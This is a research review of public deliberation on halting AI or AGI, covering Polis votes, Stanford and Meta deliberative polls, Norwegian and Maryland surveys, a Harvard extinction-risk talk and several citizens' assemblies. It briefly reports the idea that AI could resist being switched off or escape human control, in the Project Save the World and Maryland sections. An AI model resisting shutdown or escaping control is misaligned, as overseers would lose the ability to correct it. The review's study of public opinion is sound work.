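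Passes reduce how often Polis shows a statement more than disagreement does. Suppose that five of the first ten voters agree with a proposal to halt AGI. If the other five pass because they don't know what AGI is, Polis will show the proposal less than a third as often as if they had disagreed, all else equal. An unfamiliar term could therefore keep most participants from seeing a proposal. A proposal to stop all AI would be less likely to have this problem, because more people know what AI is.

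Gelauff found that a software error switched off these preferences between March 2025 and July 2026, so they probably did not affect the Oxford vote. They would have made little difference anyway, because the vote had only 20 statements. They matter most in conversations with hundreds of statements, where few participants see them all.

Statements on Polis also win agreement easily. In Gelauff's study, 82% of statements with at least ten votes had more agreement than disagreement. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 consultation on priorities for AI governance in which 307 of the 389 statements each won agreement from at least 70% of voters. The participants were volunteers, and about half worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues warn that such consensus may break down over narrower decisions.

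By that standard, the 64% support in Oxford for slowing AI down is low. The statement ranked 16th of 20 by overall agreement, behind proposals such as teaching children to question AI and telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most voters would give up nothing under those proposals, while slowing AI down would delay its benefits as well as its harms. An organiser who reported only the top statements would leave out the slowdown, although more than twice as many voters supported it as opposed it. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says that organisers usually pass on both consensus and divisive statements to a further discussion among citizens, interested parties or decision makers. Participants there could discuss what slowing down would involve and whether they would accept a halt to some kinds of AI instead.

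## Studies that measure opinion before and after information or discussion

Participants on Polis vote alone, so their votes can't show what they would think after discussing a proposal. Several research teams have asked people the same questions about AI before and after they learned about it or discussed it. People who discussed chatbots or government software mostly became more favourable to AI, while people who attended an event about extinction became more worried. No published study of this kind seems to have asked about halting the development of AI, AGI or superintelligence, so these results are only indirect evidence about support for halting all AI or only AGI.

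### Stanford's forums with Meta

Most of the evidence comes from deliberative polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised. The lab's main partner on AI has been Meta, which owns Facebook. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its own products.

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online for a weekend to discuss how chatbots should behave, and received a 50-page information pack. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 proposals on questions such as whether a chatbot must tell users that it is a bot and whether it may act as a romantic partner. None of the proposals would have stopped a company from developing chatbots.

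Meta and the lab held similar forums on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) in 2024 and on wearable AI, such as smart glasses, in November 2025. At all three forums, participants said whether AI had a positive impact on their everyday life, their work and their personal life. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) combines the three answers into one measure.

| Forum | Country | Positive before | Positive after | Change in points |
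|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4 |
| 2023, chatbots | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +9 |
| 2023, chatbots | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +5 |
| 2023, chatbots | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +5 |
| 2024, AI agents | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +12 |
| 2024, AI agents | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +12 |
| 2024, AI agents | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8 |
| 2024, AI agents | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +12 |
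| 2024, AI agents | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1 |
| 2025, wearable AI | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9 |

Participants became more positive in all ten samples, though barely in South Africa. But American opinion had become so much more negative between 2023 and 2025 that the 2025 participants were less positive after their forum than the 2023 participants had been before theirs. The two groups were made up of different people, but the comparison suggests that two years of news and experience can affect opinion more than a weekend of discussion.

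The lab doesn't appear to have published control-group figures for this question, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to the forums. Some participants may have changed their minds because the invitation led them to try a chatbot and they liked it, rather than because of the arguments they heard. In the United States, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys in 2023.

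### What the control groups showed

Chang and colleagues estimate the forum's effect on support for a proposal by subtracting the average change in a control group from the average change among participants. If support rose by 0.8 points on the 0–10 scale among participants and by 0.3 among controls, the estimated effect is 0.5 points.

The comparison covers 36 items in each country. The forum had a statistically significant effect on 11 items in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. About two items per country would be significant by chance even if the forum had no effect, so the American result is only slightly above what chance would produce.

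In the United States, discussion had its largest effect on support for a proposal to let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Support fell by 0.6 points more among participants than among controls, and by 1.1 points more in Brazil.

The item closest to a ban was a proposal to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, excluding romance. In Germany, support for this limit fell by 0.4 points more among participants than among controls, while support for letting informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romance, rose by 0.6 points more. The other three countries showed no significant effect on either item. Discussion may have reduced German opposition to romantic chatbots, but with 144 comparisons, a few results like these are likely to arise by chance.

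The control groups are also less comparable with the participants than they look. YouGov recruited both groups by interviewing 4,082 Americans, and 1,357 were interested in taking part. It assigned 968 of these to the forum and 389 to the control group. Only 41% of those assigned to the forum took part, while 61% of the control group completed the second survey. People who spent a weekend taking part may have been more open to persuasion or fonder of technology, and weighting by age, sex and education would not correct for that.

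Small changes in an average can also hide large changes among individuals. A proposal with 50% support before and after a forum may have lost many of its supporters and gained as many new ones. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) measures such changes with a rank correlation, which is 1 if participants stay in the same order from most to least supportive and falls as more pairs swap places. In the 2023 forum, the correlation was lower among participants than among controls on 93% of the questions.

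### More positive about AI, and keener on rules

The 2024 forum brought together nearly 900 people in five countries, with a control group of 1,033. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) gives the forum's two questions: how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. Neither question let participants answer that companies should stop building agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the research centre that houses the lab, reports that participants became more likely to agree that agents save companies time and less likely to call proactive agents intrusive. Most still wanted agents to ask for consent and be open about what they were doing.

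The 2025 forum on wearable AI is better evidence on this point because it asked about rules directly. The 319 American participants became more positive about AI, but support for having no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. Opposition to glasses that constantly process the wearer's surroundings and start recording without being told to rose from 55% to 73%. A fall in the share with no opinion, from 13% to 4%, accounts for about half of that rise. People who had never thought about smart glasses seem to have formed a view over the weekend, mostly a negative one. Again, the lab compares participants with a control group only before the forum, so there is no control comparison for the changes.

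Participants also took a short knowledge test. The share who could identify the correct description of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, rose from 51% to 79%. The share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%. A weekend is evidently long enough for most people to learn the terms in a question about halting frontier models, but learning how the models work may take longer. People would need that knowledge to judge arguments about whether the models can be made safe.

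### Two deliberations outside Meta's series

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national deliberative poll in the United States. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab's announcement, reports 202 participants nationally and another 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on software that makes predictions and decisions about people in areas such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The law doesn't cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, or AGI. The announcement mentions no question about a halt and doesn't report whether opinions changed among participants or controls.

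A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum with six corporate partners, including Microsoft, Meta and the AI company Cohere. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports their conclusions without percentages or control-group results. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Their position on medical and financial agents resembles a conditional pause, but it covers only particular uses, and companies could meet the condition almost at once.

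All these forums began from the premise that companies will build the technology, as might be expected with AI companies as partners. Outside advisers checked the lab's briefing materials for balance, and the results on smart glasses show that participants felt free to reject a product's selling points. But even a balanced set of arguments about how chatbots should behave doesn't address whether anyone should build more powerful chatbots.

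### An experiment on AI in Norwegian public services

A smaller deliberative poll in Norway gives clearer evidence that discussion can raise support for AI, because its researchers also published before-and-after results for the control group. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) covers two one-day events in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Participants rated their support for three government uses of AI before and after, on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). The table gives the averages for 118 people who deliberated and 89 controls.

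| AI would help decide | Deliberators before | Deliberators after | Controls before | Controls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where refugees settle | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Who on sick leave is invited to a meeting about returning to work | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Which prisoners get parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Support rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points more among deliberators than among controls, a large effect on a seven-point scale. The increase wasn't confined to trivial uses. For parole, a serious decision about people's freedom and public safety, the average moved from mild opposition to mild support.

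The abstract, on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, links the rise in support to participants' greater knowledge of the concrete uses. That is plausible, but the same participants also met other people and listened to confident experts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of knowledge. The sample also overrepresented people with higher education. Of the 24,001 people the researchers selected at random, fewer than 1% took part, and 61% of those had higher education, compared with 36% of those who did not take part. The researchers adjusted the results for age, gender and county, which made almost no difference, but not for education.

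Participants were asked whether the government should be open to new uses of AI. They never considered stopping it from using AI it already had. Greater support therefore means less resistance to AI's expansion, which is related to, but not the same as, opposition to a halt.

### Information without discussion in the Maryland survey

Putting the briefing inside a survey is a cheaper way to inform people. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this with 1,202 US adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents spent about 20 minutes alone at a screen, reading background on AI and then arguments for and against each proposal. According to the program's report, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text to make sure it was balanced and included the strongest arguments.

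The full questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers extreme risk as well as everyday problems. Respondents first read that AI could help create life-saving drugs and add trillions of dollars to the world economy. They then read that some experts fear highly intelligent, autonomous programs that could "become uncontrollable by humans" and cause massive harm, and that other experts think this fear is exaggerated. Respondents were told that the survey would return to such long-term concerns, but the only related proposal that follows is about autonomous weapons, and no question covers what should be done about AI that escapes control.

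The arguments were mostly about regulation. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test before release. Among respondents, 83% found it convincing that the government has a duty to act before harm occurs, and 60% found it convincing that it should wait for clear evidence of a problem, so at least 43% found both arguments convincing. 84% found an argument for caution "even if it means slowing down some innovation" convincing. In the end, 79% favoured requiring the tests.

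This proposal contains a small conditional halt, because a program that failed its tests would not be approved for general use. PauseAI wants a similar rule for dangerous general-purpose models. The survey also included two outright bans, one on deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of people or events) in campaign advertisements and one on weapons that fire without a human decision. Respondents considered the argument that countries and terrorist groups outside a weapons treaty would gain an advantage. Although 60% found this argument convincing, 74% favoured working towards the treaty. People can evidently take the problem of rivals seriously and still support a ban, at least when it covers a single frightening use.

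The survey asked for opinions on the proposals only after the briefing, so it can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. Its results can be roughly compared with those of a February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults, described in Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the programme took its questions from earlier in-depth surveys that included briefings and arguments, which implies that the 2026 respondents did not get the full briefings and arguments.

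| Proposal | In favour, 2025, after briefing and arguments | In favour, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release for AI that makes important decisions | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 74% | 79% |
| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | not asked | 77% |

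Support averaged about two points lower in the survey with the briefing. The gap would probably have been larger if reading arguments on both sides strongly affected support for regulation, though a change in opinion during the six months between the surveys could have hidden such an effect. The programme also picked questions that had already been popular with both parties, so the comparison covers only proposals that keep most of their support when people read counterarguments.

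The question about a treaty on large-scale AI is the closest the programme came to measuring support for a limit on advanced AI. But "regulate" could mean anything from requiring safety reports to banning training, so the 77% can't be counted as support for a halt.

### The Harvard event on extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after a book talk by Nate Soares at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. About 180 people attended. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated.

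Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He and Kestin then talked for 35 minutes, with Kestin raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones at the start and the end, and 89 completed it both times.

The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because it can only jump from one range to the next. The mean, calculated from the ranges' midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 people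 raised it and six lowered it.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most. The apparent reversal among experts consists of two people, and Kestin and Soares rightly treat it as weak evidence.

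Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The audience's average confidence in its risk estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about a book that predicts human extinction, and they were not representative of the public. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. People who find the idea of extinction from AI absurd mostly didn't attend, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to the talk.

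The lack of a control group matters less here than it would over a longer period, because no news could have changed many minds in an hour. But a control group would have helped to rule out the possibility that people raised their estimates to please the speaker, or because they were answering the same question twice. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If sceptics were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results overstate the effect.

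Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study. He and Kestin disclose this, and the published numbers are detailed enough to show that the average shift was modest. But the study would be more credible if someone other than the speaker had run it.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask about a halt. Attendees could put the risk at 70% if nobody intervened, agree with the statement about a global priority, and still prefer safety research or regulation to a halt. That statement was written for a 2023 declaration, which the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed while their companies went on developing AI.

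### Whether the topic determines the direction

These results suggest the hypothesis that discussing everyday uses of AI may soften opposition to AI in general, while discussing extreme risk may harden opposition to AGI. If so, the same people could oppose halting AI after the first kind of discussion and favour halting AGI after the second.

Newcomers seem to have moved most in both settings, which suggests that people without a settled opinion, as is the case for most people on AGI, move in the direction of whatever they hear. In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, says that the shift towards positive views in 2023 was "especially notable among those previously unfamiliar with AI". At Harvard, people with little knowledge of extinction risk became the most worried.

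The studies also differed in more than their topic. Meta's samples were weighted to match national populations, and its participants heard vetted arguments for and against each proposal. Soares's audience was self-selected and heard an advocate, though the moderator challenged him. The questions were different too. Stanford asked whether AI has a positive impact on people's lives, while Kestin and Soares asked about the chance of catastrophe. A person who heard both discussions might give higher answers to both questions afterward.

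A rival explanation is that people move towards the side that argues best or longest, whatever the topic. An hour-long talk arguing that AGI would cure cancer might well make an audience more favourable to AGI. The existing studies can't rule this out, because none of them compares hopeful and alarming discussions of the same technology.

The hypothesis is also too simple about everyday uses. Discussion made people more hostile to smart glasses that record at will and to chatbots that secretly use old conversations, although both are ordinary products. It made Norwegians less hostile to AI in parole decisions, where the stakes are high. Both unpopular products involved a loss of control for the user. If people are reacting to that loss, discussing AGI could harden opposition even without any mention of extinction, because loss of control is the central worry about AGI. But this explanation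 was proposed after the results were known and needs its own test.

### An experiment that could test it

A proper test would randomly assign people from one national sample to four groups. One would discuss everyday uses of AI, another extreme risks, a third both, and the fourth something unrelated. All would meet for the same length of time, in the same format, with equally strong arguments on each side. An organiser with no stake in the result would run the test.

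Everyone would answer the same questions before the discussion, after it, and again some months later. Two of the questions would be whether governments should halt the development of all AI and whether they should halt the development of AGI. The second would define AGI, and the wording would otherwise be identical. Both would offer regulation as an alternative and allow "don't know". If the hypothesis is right, talking about everyday uses would lower support for halting all AI, and talking about extreme risks would raise support for halting AGI, compared with the unrelated discussion. The design would also show any spillover, such as fear of AGI turning people against AI in general.

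The organiser could test the rival explanation by further splitting the groups that discuss extreme risk, with a critic of AGI opening half the sessions and a supporter opening the rest. If the opening speaker affected opinions more than the topic did, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 policy topics, six of them from the 2023 Meta forum. Three quarters discussed their topic with a chatbot, and the rest talked to one about travel. Opinions among those who discussed the policies tended to move in the same direction as in the original deliberative polls, while opinions among those who talked about travel did not. This indicates that the content of the conversation contributed to the changes.

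A chatbot is an imperfect substitute for a group, though. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not narrow as it had in the deliberative polls. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites earlier experiments that separated the effects of different parts of a deliberative poll. Researchers could also use this approach to find out whether reading, discussion or the experts changed participants' opinions.

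The number of participants limits what any such study can detect. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 202 people and a 50% result, this is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 202) = 0.069, or about 7 points either way.

| People | Example | Margin for a 50% result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A small citizens' assembly | about 15 points |
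| 52 | Colorado participants, October 2025 | about 14 points |
| 202 | National participants, October 2025 | about 7 points |
| 319 | Meta's forum on wearable AI | about 5 points |
| 1,202 | The Maryland survey | about 3 points |

The real uncertainty is larger, because weighting adds error and the people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. The formula doesn't apply to the Harvard audience, which wasn't a random sample.

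Asking the same people twice gives a more precise estimate of change, since only those who switch sides affect it. Suppose 15% of 202 participants switch to supporting a halt and 5% switch away from it. Support then rises by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. But the experiment has to compare changes between conditions, and with 202 people in each, the margin for that comparison would be about 8 or 9 points. An effect as large as the rise in positive views at Meta's 2025 forum could easily go undetected.

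If about a fifth of participants changed sides, a study would need nearly 400 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference between two conditions. Four conditions would take about 1,600 people, roughly as many as took part in Meta's 2023 forum. The study would need still more if members of the same small group swayed one another in the same direction, because people who persuade each other provide less information than the same number deciding separately.

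A single group of 40 people is far too small to estimate how much of the whole population would support a ban on AGI after the same discussion. If 60% of the group ended up supporting a ban, the share in the population could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, even if the group were a perfect random sample.

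## Citizens' assemblies, juries and panels on AI

Because members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, they can call for a halt even if the organisers never mention one. No assembly, jury or panel chosen by lot appears to have called for a halt to all AI, AGI or superintelligence. But no organiser appears to have asked such a group about a halt, so the lack of such a call is hard to interpret.

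### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The best-documented case is an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes how the organisers chose the members. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political position.

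The volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree and less likely to place themselves on the right. The weighted lottery more than corrected the educational bias (37.5% of members had a degree, compared with 44% of respondents) and partly corrected the political one. It couldn't correct for whatever led residents of 177 out of 7,000 households to volunteer for two weekends of discussion about AI.

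The questionnaire didn't ask about a halt, but 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, which is the fear behind most campaigns for a halt. More were this concerned about hacking (81%) and about deepfakes and disinformation (77%), and slightly fewer about job losses (59%). Respondents could pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI got 21.3% of the answers, and data protection got 36.4%. According to the report, 68% of respondents chose data protection, which implies about 1.9 answers per person, so about 40% of respondents must have chosen preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

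Members therefore probably arrived with some worry about losing control of AI, but the programme did little to develop that worry. On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and what Switzerland was doing. Two members of the national parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke about the transition to AI. The report mentions no session on AGI, extinction or a halt.

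The members chose the issues themselves. By the end of the first weekend they had eight groups of issues, which they reduced to five on the third day by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they had to choose. The report gives no vote counts and doesn't name the issue they dropped.

The participants made 20 proposals, according to the report, though its English version lists 19. They include a federal office for AI, public education, a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, a label for human-made work, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. None would stop anyone from training, releasing or using a model. Two would strengthen AI research, one of them through lasting public funding.

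The preamble, based on members' closing remarks, comes closer to the concerns of people who want a halt. It describes AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", rejects an "all-AI" world, and says everyone should be free not to use AI. It also calls for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously. Strict enough limits could rule out much of what companies mean by AGI, but the members did not turn them into a proposal. The preamble also urges society to seize AI's opportunities.

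Some members of the Swiss assembly may well have wanted a halt. If only 5% of the population wanted to stop AI altogether, a random group of 40 would still have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>) of including at least one such person. Any members who held this view either kept quiet or failed to persuade enough of the others. The report doesn't show which, so it isn't evidence that members considered a halt and rejected it.

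EPFL also had an interest in the outcome. It develops AI, helped to pay for the assembly and supplied the main lecturer, and the proposal on research funding names it as a possible recipient. Members rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is good evidence that the sessions felt fair, but members could not judge what the organisers had left out.

The 39 members who completed the exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The shift was statistically significant, but the organisers had no control group. Participants in Meta's forums had also become more positive.

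### The UK's People's Panel on AI

Members of the People's Panel on AI discussed stopping AI and slowing it down. The panel met in the week of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted in November 2023 to discuss the risks of the most capable models. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, organised the panel with the consultancy Hopkins Van Mil. The organisers said in an online discussion with three of the members that they had designed and run the whole process in six weeks (Connected by Data, 2024).

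The members came from across England. They spent the week hearing from experts, comparing their own experiences and attending the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes the day they moved from exploring AI to deciding how society should respond. They began with sessions on AI and the future of work, then watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary, where working groups had reported their conclusions.

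The panel did not recommend stopping or slowing AI. Its first recommendation was a global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, which should include the global south (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The second was a system of governance for the UK that includes citizens. Members also wanted more public awareness of AI and support for workers.

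A halt on AGI would probably need something like the global body that the panel put first, because a company stopped in one country could move to another. But the members didn't ask this body to halt anything. They may have thought a halt undesirable, impractical or less useful than their other ideas. They also had only a few days before presenting their conclusions in public, which favours recommendations that no member strongly opposes. There is no record of a vote on a halt, so we know only that the panel discussed the idea and did not adopt it.

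### Panels in Belgium, Germany and South Korea

Belgium held a larger panel in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random (Agence Europe, *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The panel met over three weekends between February and April, according to AGE Platform Europe, a network that represents older people. Members heard speakers from universities, government, civil society and business, and adopted their report almost unanimously (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

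The panel's task allowed its members to oppose some kinds of AI. Missions Publiques, which helped run the panel, explains in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members wrote a vision of what is and is not desirable in AI's development, rather than a list of recommendations. Their nine key messages together ask for a "responsible, ambitious and beneficial" approach to AI. The first, reproduced in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), is that AI should help people at work without replacing them.

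The Belgian panel wanted an ambitious approach to AI, so it evidently didn't want to stop all of it. This makes it somewhat better evidence against support for a general halt than the Swiss assembly. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, since a person can be ambitious about medical software and still oppose building a machine more intelligent than any human. The wish that AI should not replace people suggests support for halting AGI, because AGI could replace them in most office jobs.

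In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, a citizens' jury called "AI and Freedom" considered a much narrower question: how the public can take part in publicly funded AI research. *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research* (2025) reports nine recommendations, including secure infrastructure for people to donate data, a place to submit ideas for research, and a permanent citizens' jury on AI in transport. Whether to stop the research was outside the jury's question, so the lack of such a proposal doesn't show whether jurors would have supported one.

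Euiyoung Kim, a Seoul National University professor who advises South Korea's president on AI strategy, led an assembly of 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district. They deliberated on climate policy, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). The assembly used AI only as a tool, to help other residents write submissions and then to sort and summarise them for its members.

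The second was about AI. In September 2026 a presidential committee recruited 200 people aged 15 and over by dialling random telephone numbers. It reserved half the places for those aged 15 to 34, reasoning that they will live with AI's effects longest. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) describes ten days of study at home, with briefing materials, online lectures and questions to experts, followed by a two-day conference. The agenda was income security, jobs, public services and how to pay for them. Twenty participants and 20 experts were then to turn the conclusions into policy proposals by November.

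The committee wanted participants to identify issues for themselves and avoided dividing them into opposing sides. Participants could therefore have asked whether the transition to AI should happen at all, but the question they were given, what society should look like "in the AI era", assumes that it will.

### The global coalition and the missing assembly on AGI

Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizen deliberations, has a much larger plan. With Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it launched the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*, the first round is meant to involve over 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries through local citizens' assemblies and deliberative polling. The governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom support the coalition,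 as do more than 80 civil society organisations and companies.

The coalition doesn't appear to have published results from the wider assemblies. Its pilot, also in February 2025, was a two-day event in Paris for about 70 students from the École normale supérieure and other institutions of its university. ENS-PSL reports that they discussed AI with experts and drafted an action plan for "fair and sustainable AI". Because the participants were all students, they were not a sample of the public, however they were selected. One supporter of work on AI safety complained that the programme mentioned safety only vaguely, and expected most of the national assemblies to dilute the subject too.

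No assembly in 2026 seems to have filled the gap. A global citizens' assembly that finished by March was about climate and food, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange brought together 99 people for one day that spring, but they were stakeholders rather than a cross-section of the public. They made proposals on skills, infrastructure and health data, and also proposed a standing citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks for a permanent link between such assemblies and the United Nations' talks on AI, and announces a case book of public participation in AI from every continent.

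The nearest thing to a citizens' assembly on AGI is still a proposal. In September 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang suggested a global citizens' assembly on the pace of the most capable AI. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want it to be independent of AI companies and national governments. It would consider a slowdown, which could include a pause. A month earlier, Landemore had pointed out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the methods for national and global assemblies exist but lack a mandate.

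### Project Save the World's inquiry

One self-selected group did discuss a pause on AGI at some length. In late October 2025, Project Save the World, a campaigning organisation, began a five-week inquiry into the risks of AI. Fifteen people paid to register and promised to study before each weekly meeting. Eight of them took part in the final session, which Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) transcribes. They included three Russian emigrants, two Californians who study wildlife, and a Canadian scholar of violent video games. The magazine admits that the group was not chosen by lottery but presents the session as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work.

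It differed from most citizens' assemblies in other ways too. The moderator, Metta Spencer, read out a prepared list of questions and checked for agreement, often by looking for nods. She also explained in detail why some scientists expect AI to resist being switched off, but said she was not arguing for that view. Members had read articles and watched videos by authorities on AI. When Spencer introduced the question of AI escaping human control, she named only scientists who were alarmed.

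A pause wasn't on her list, but she raised it late in the session. She first asked whether the group favoured "a pause in the development of AGI", but in the next sentence she described people who want everybody to "halt all AI developments" until someone finds a way to control AI. The members then discussed "a pause" without saying what it would cover.

They disagreed mainly about whether it could work:

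- Rose Dyson thought the group's recommendations could not be carried out without a pause.
- Nitin Sonawane wanted to find a way to pause for a while and thought it possible if people worked together.
- Alexey Prokhorenko thought a pause might be needed but doubted that everyone would observe it.
- Marilyn Krieger didn't know whether a pause was possible and preferred restrictions before release.
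- Brian von Herzen did not believe that anyone could get Chinese companies to pause.
- Konstantin Samoilov called a pause useless, because "bad guys" would continue in secret.

The other two, Leon Kosals and Bill Leikam, didn't say whether they wanted a pause, though Kosals had complained earlier that experts who want to stop AI offer no feasible way to do so. Nobody in this exchange argued that a pause would delay cures or deprive people of useful products. In surveys that give both sides, such benefits are usually among the main arguments against restricting AI. They may not have come up here because of who had signed up for an inquiry into AI's risks.

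In its final recommendations, written by a committee and adopted by consensus, Project Save the World said that "ideally" the world would pause the development of AI until its basic design gives priority to human wellbeing. The group called this unrealistic for practical and economic reasons, because people already use AI in important projects. It asked instead for international regulation with enforcement, more work on safe design, and a global citizens' assembly on AI.

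The reason given for dropping the pause applies much more to a halt on all AI than to a halt on AGI, since those projects rely on today's AI. In the session, the members mostly worried about secret development and China, which are problems for either kind of halt. The inquiry may therefore have dismissed a broader halt than the one Spencer first asked about, and its members never said whether a pause on AGI alone would have been more realistic.

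### Whether a halt depends on the programme

| Group | Members | Subject of the programme | What happened to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | People from across England | AI in general, work, and the conclusions of the AI Safety Summit | Discussed, not recommended |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60, chosen by lot | What is desirable in AI's development | Messages favour an "ambitious" approach |
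| Student assembly in Paris, 2025 | About 70 students | AI's effects on society | Not the aim; students planned for "fair and sustainable AI" |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40, chosen by lot | How AI works, Swiss policy, the transition to AI | Not on the programme or among the proposals |
| Project Save the World, 2025 | 15 paying volunteers, 8 at the end | Risks of AI, including extinction | Raised by the moderator; ideal but unrealistic |
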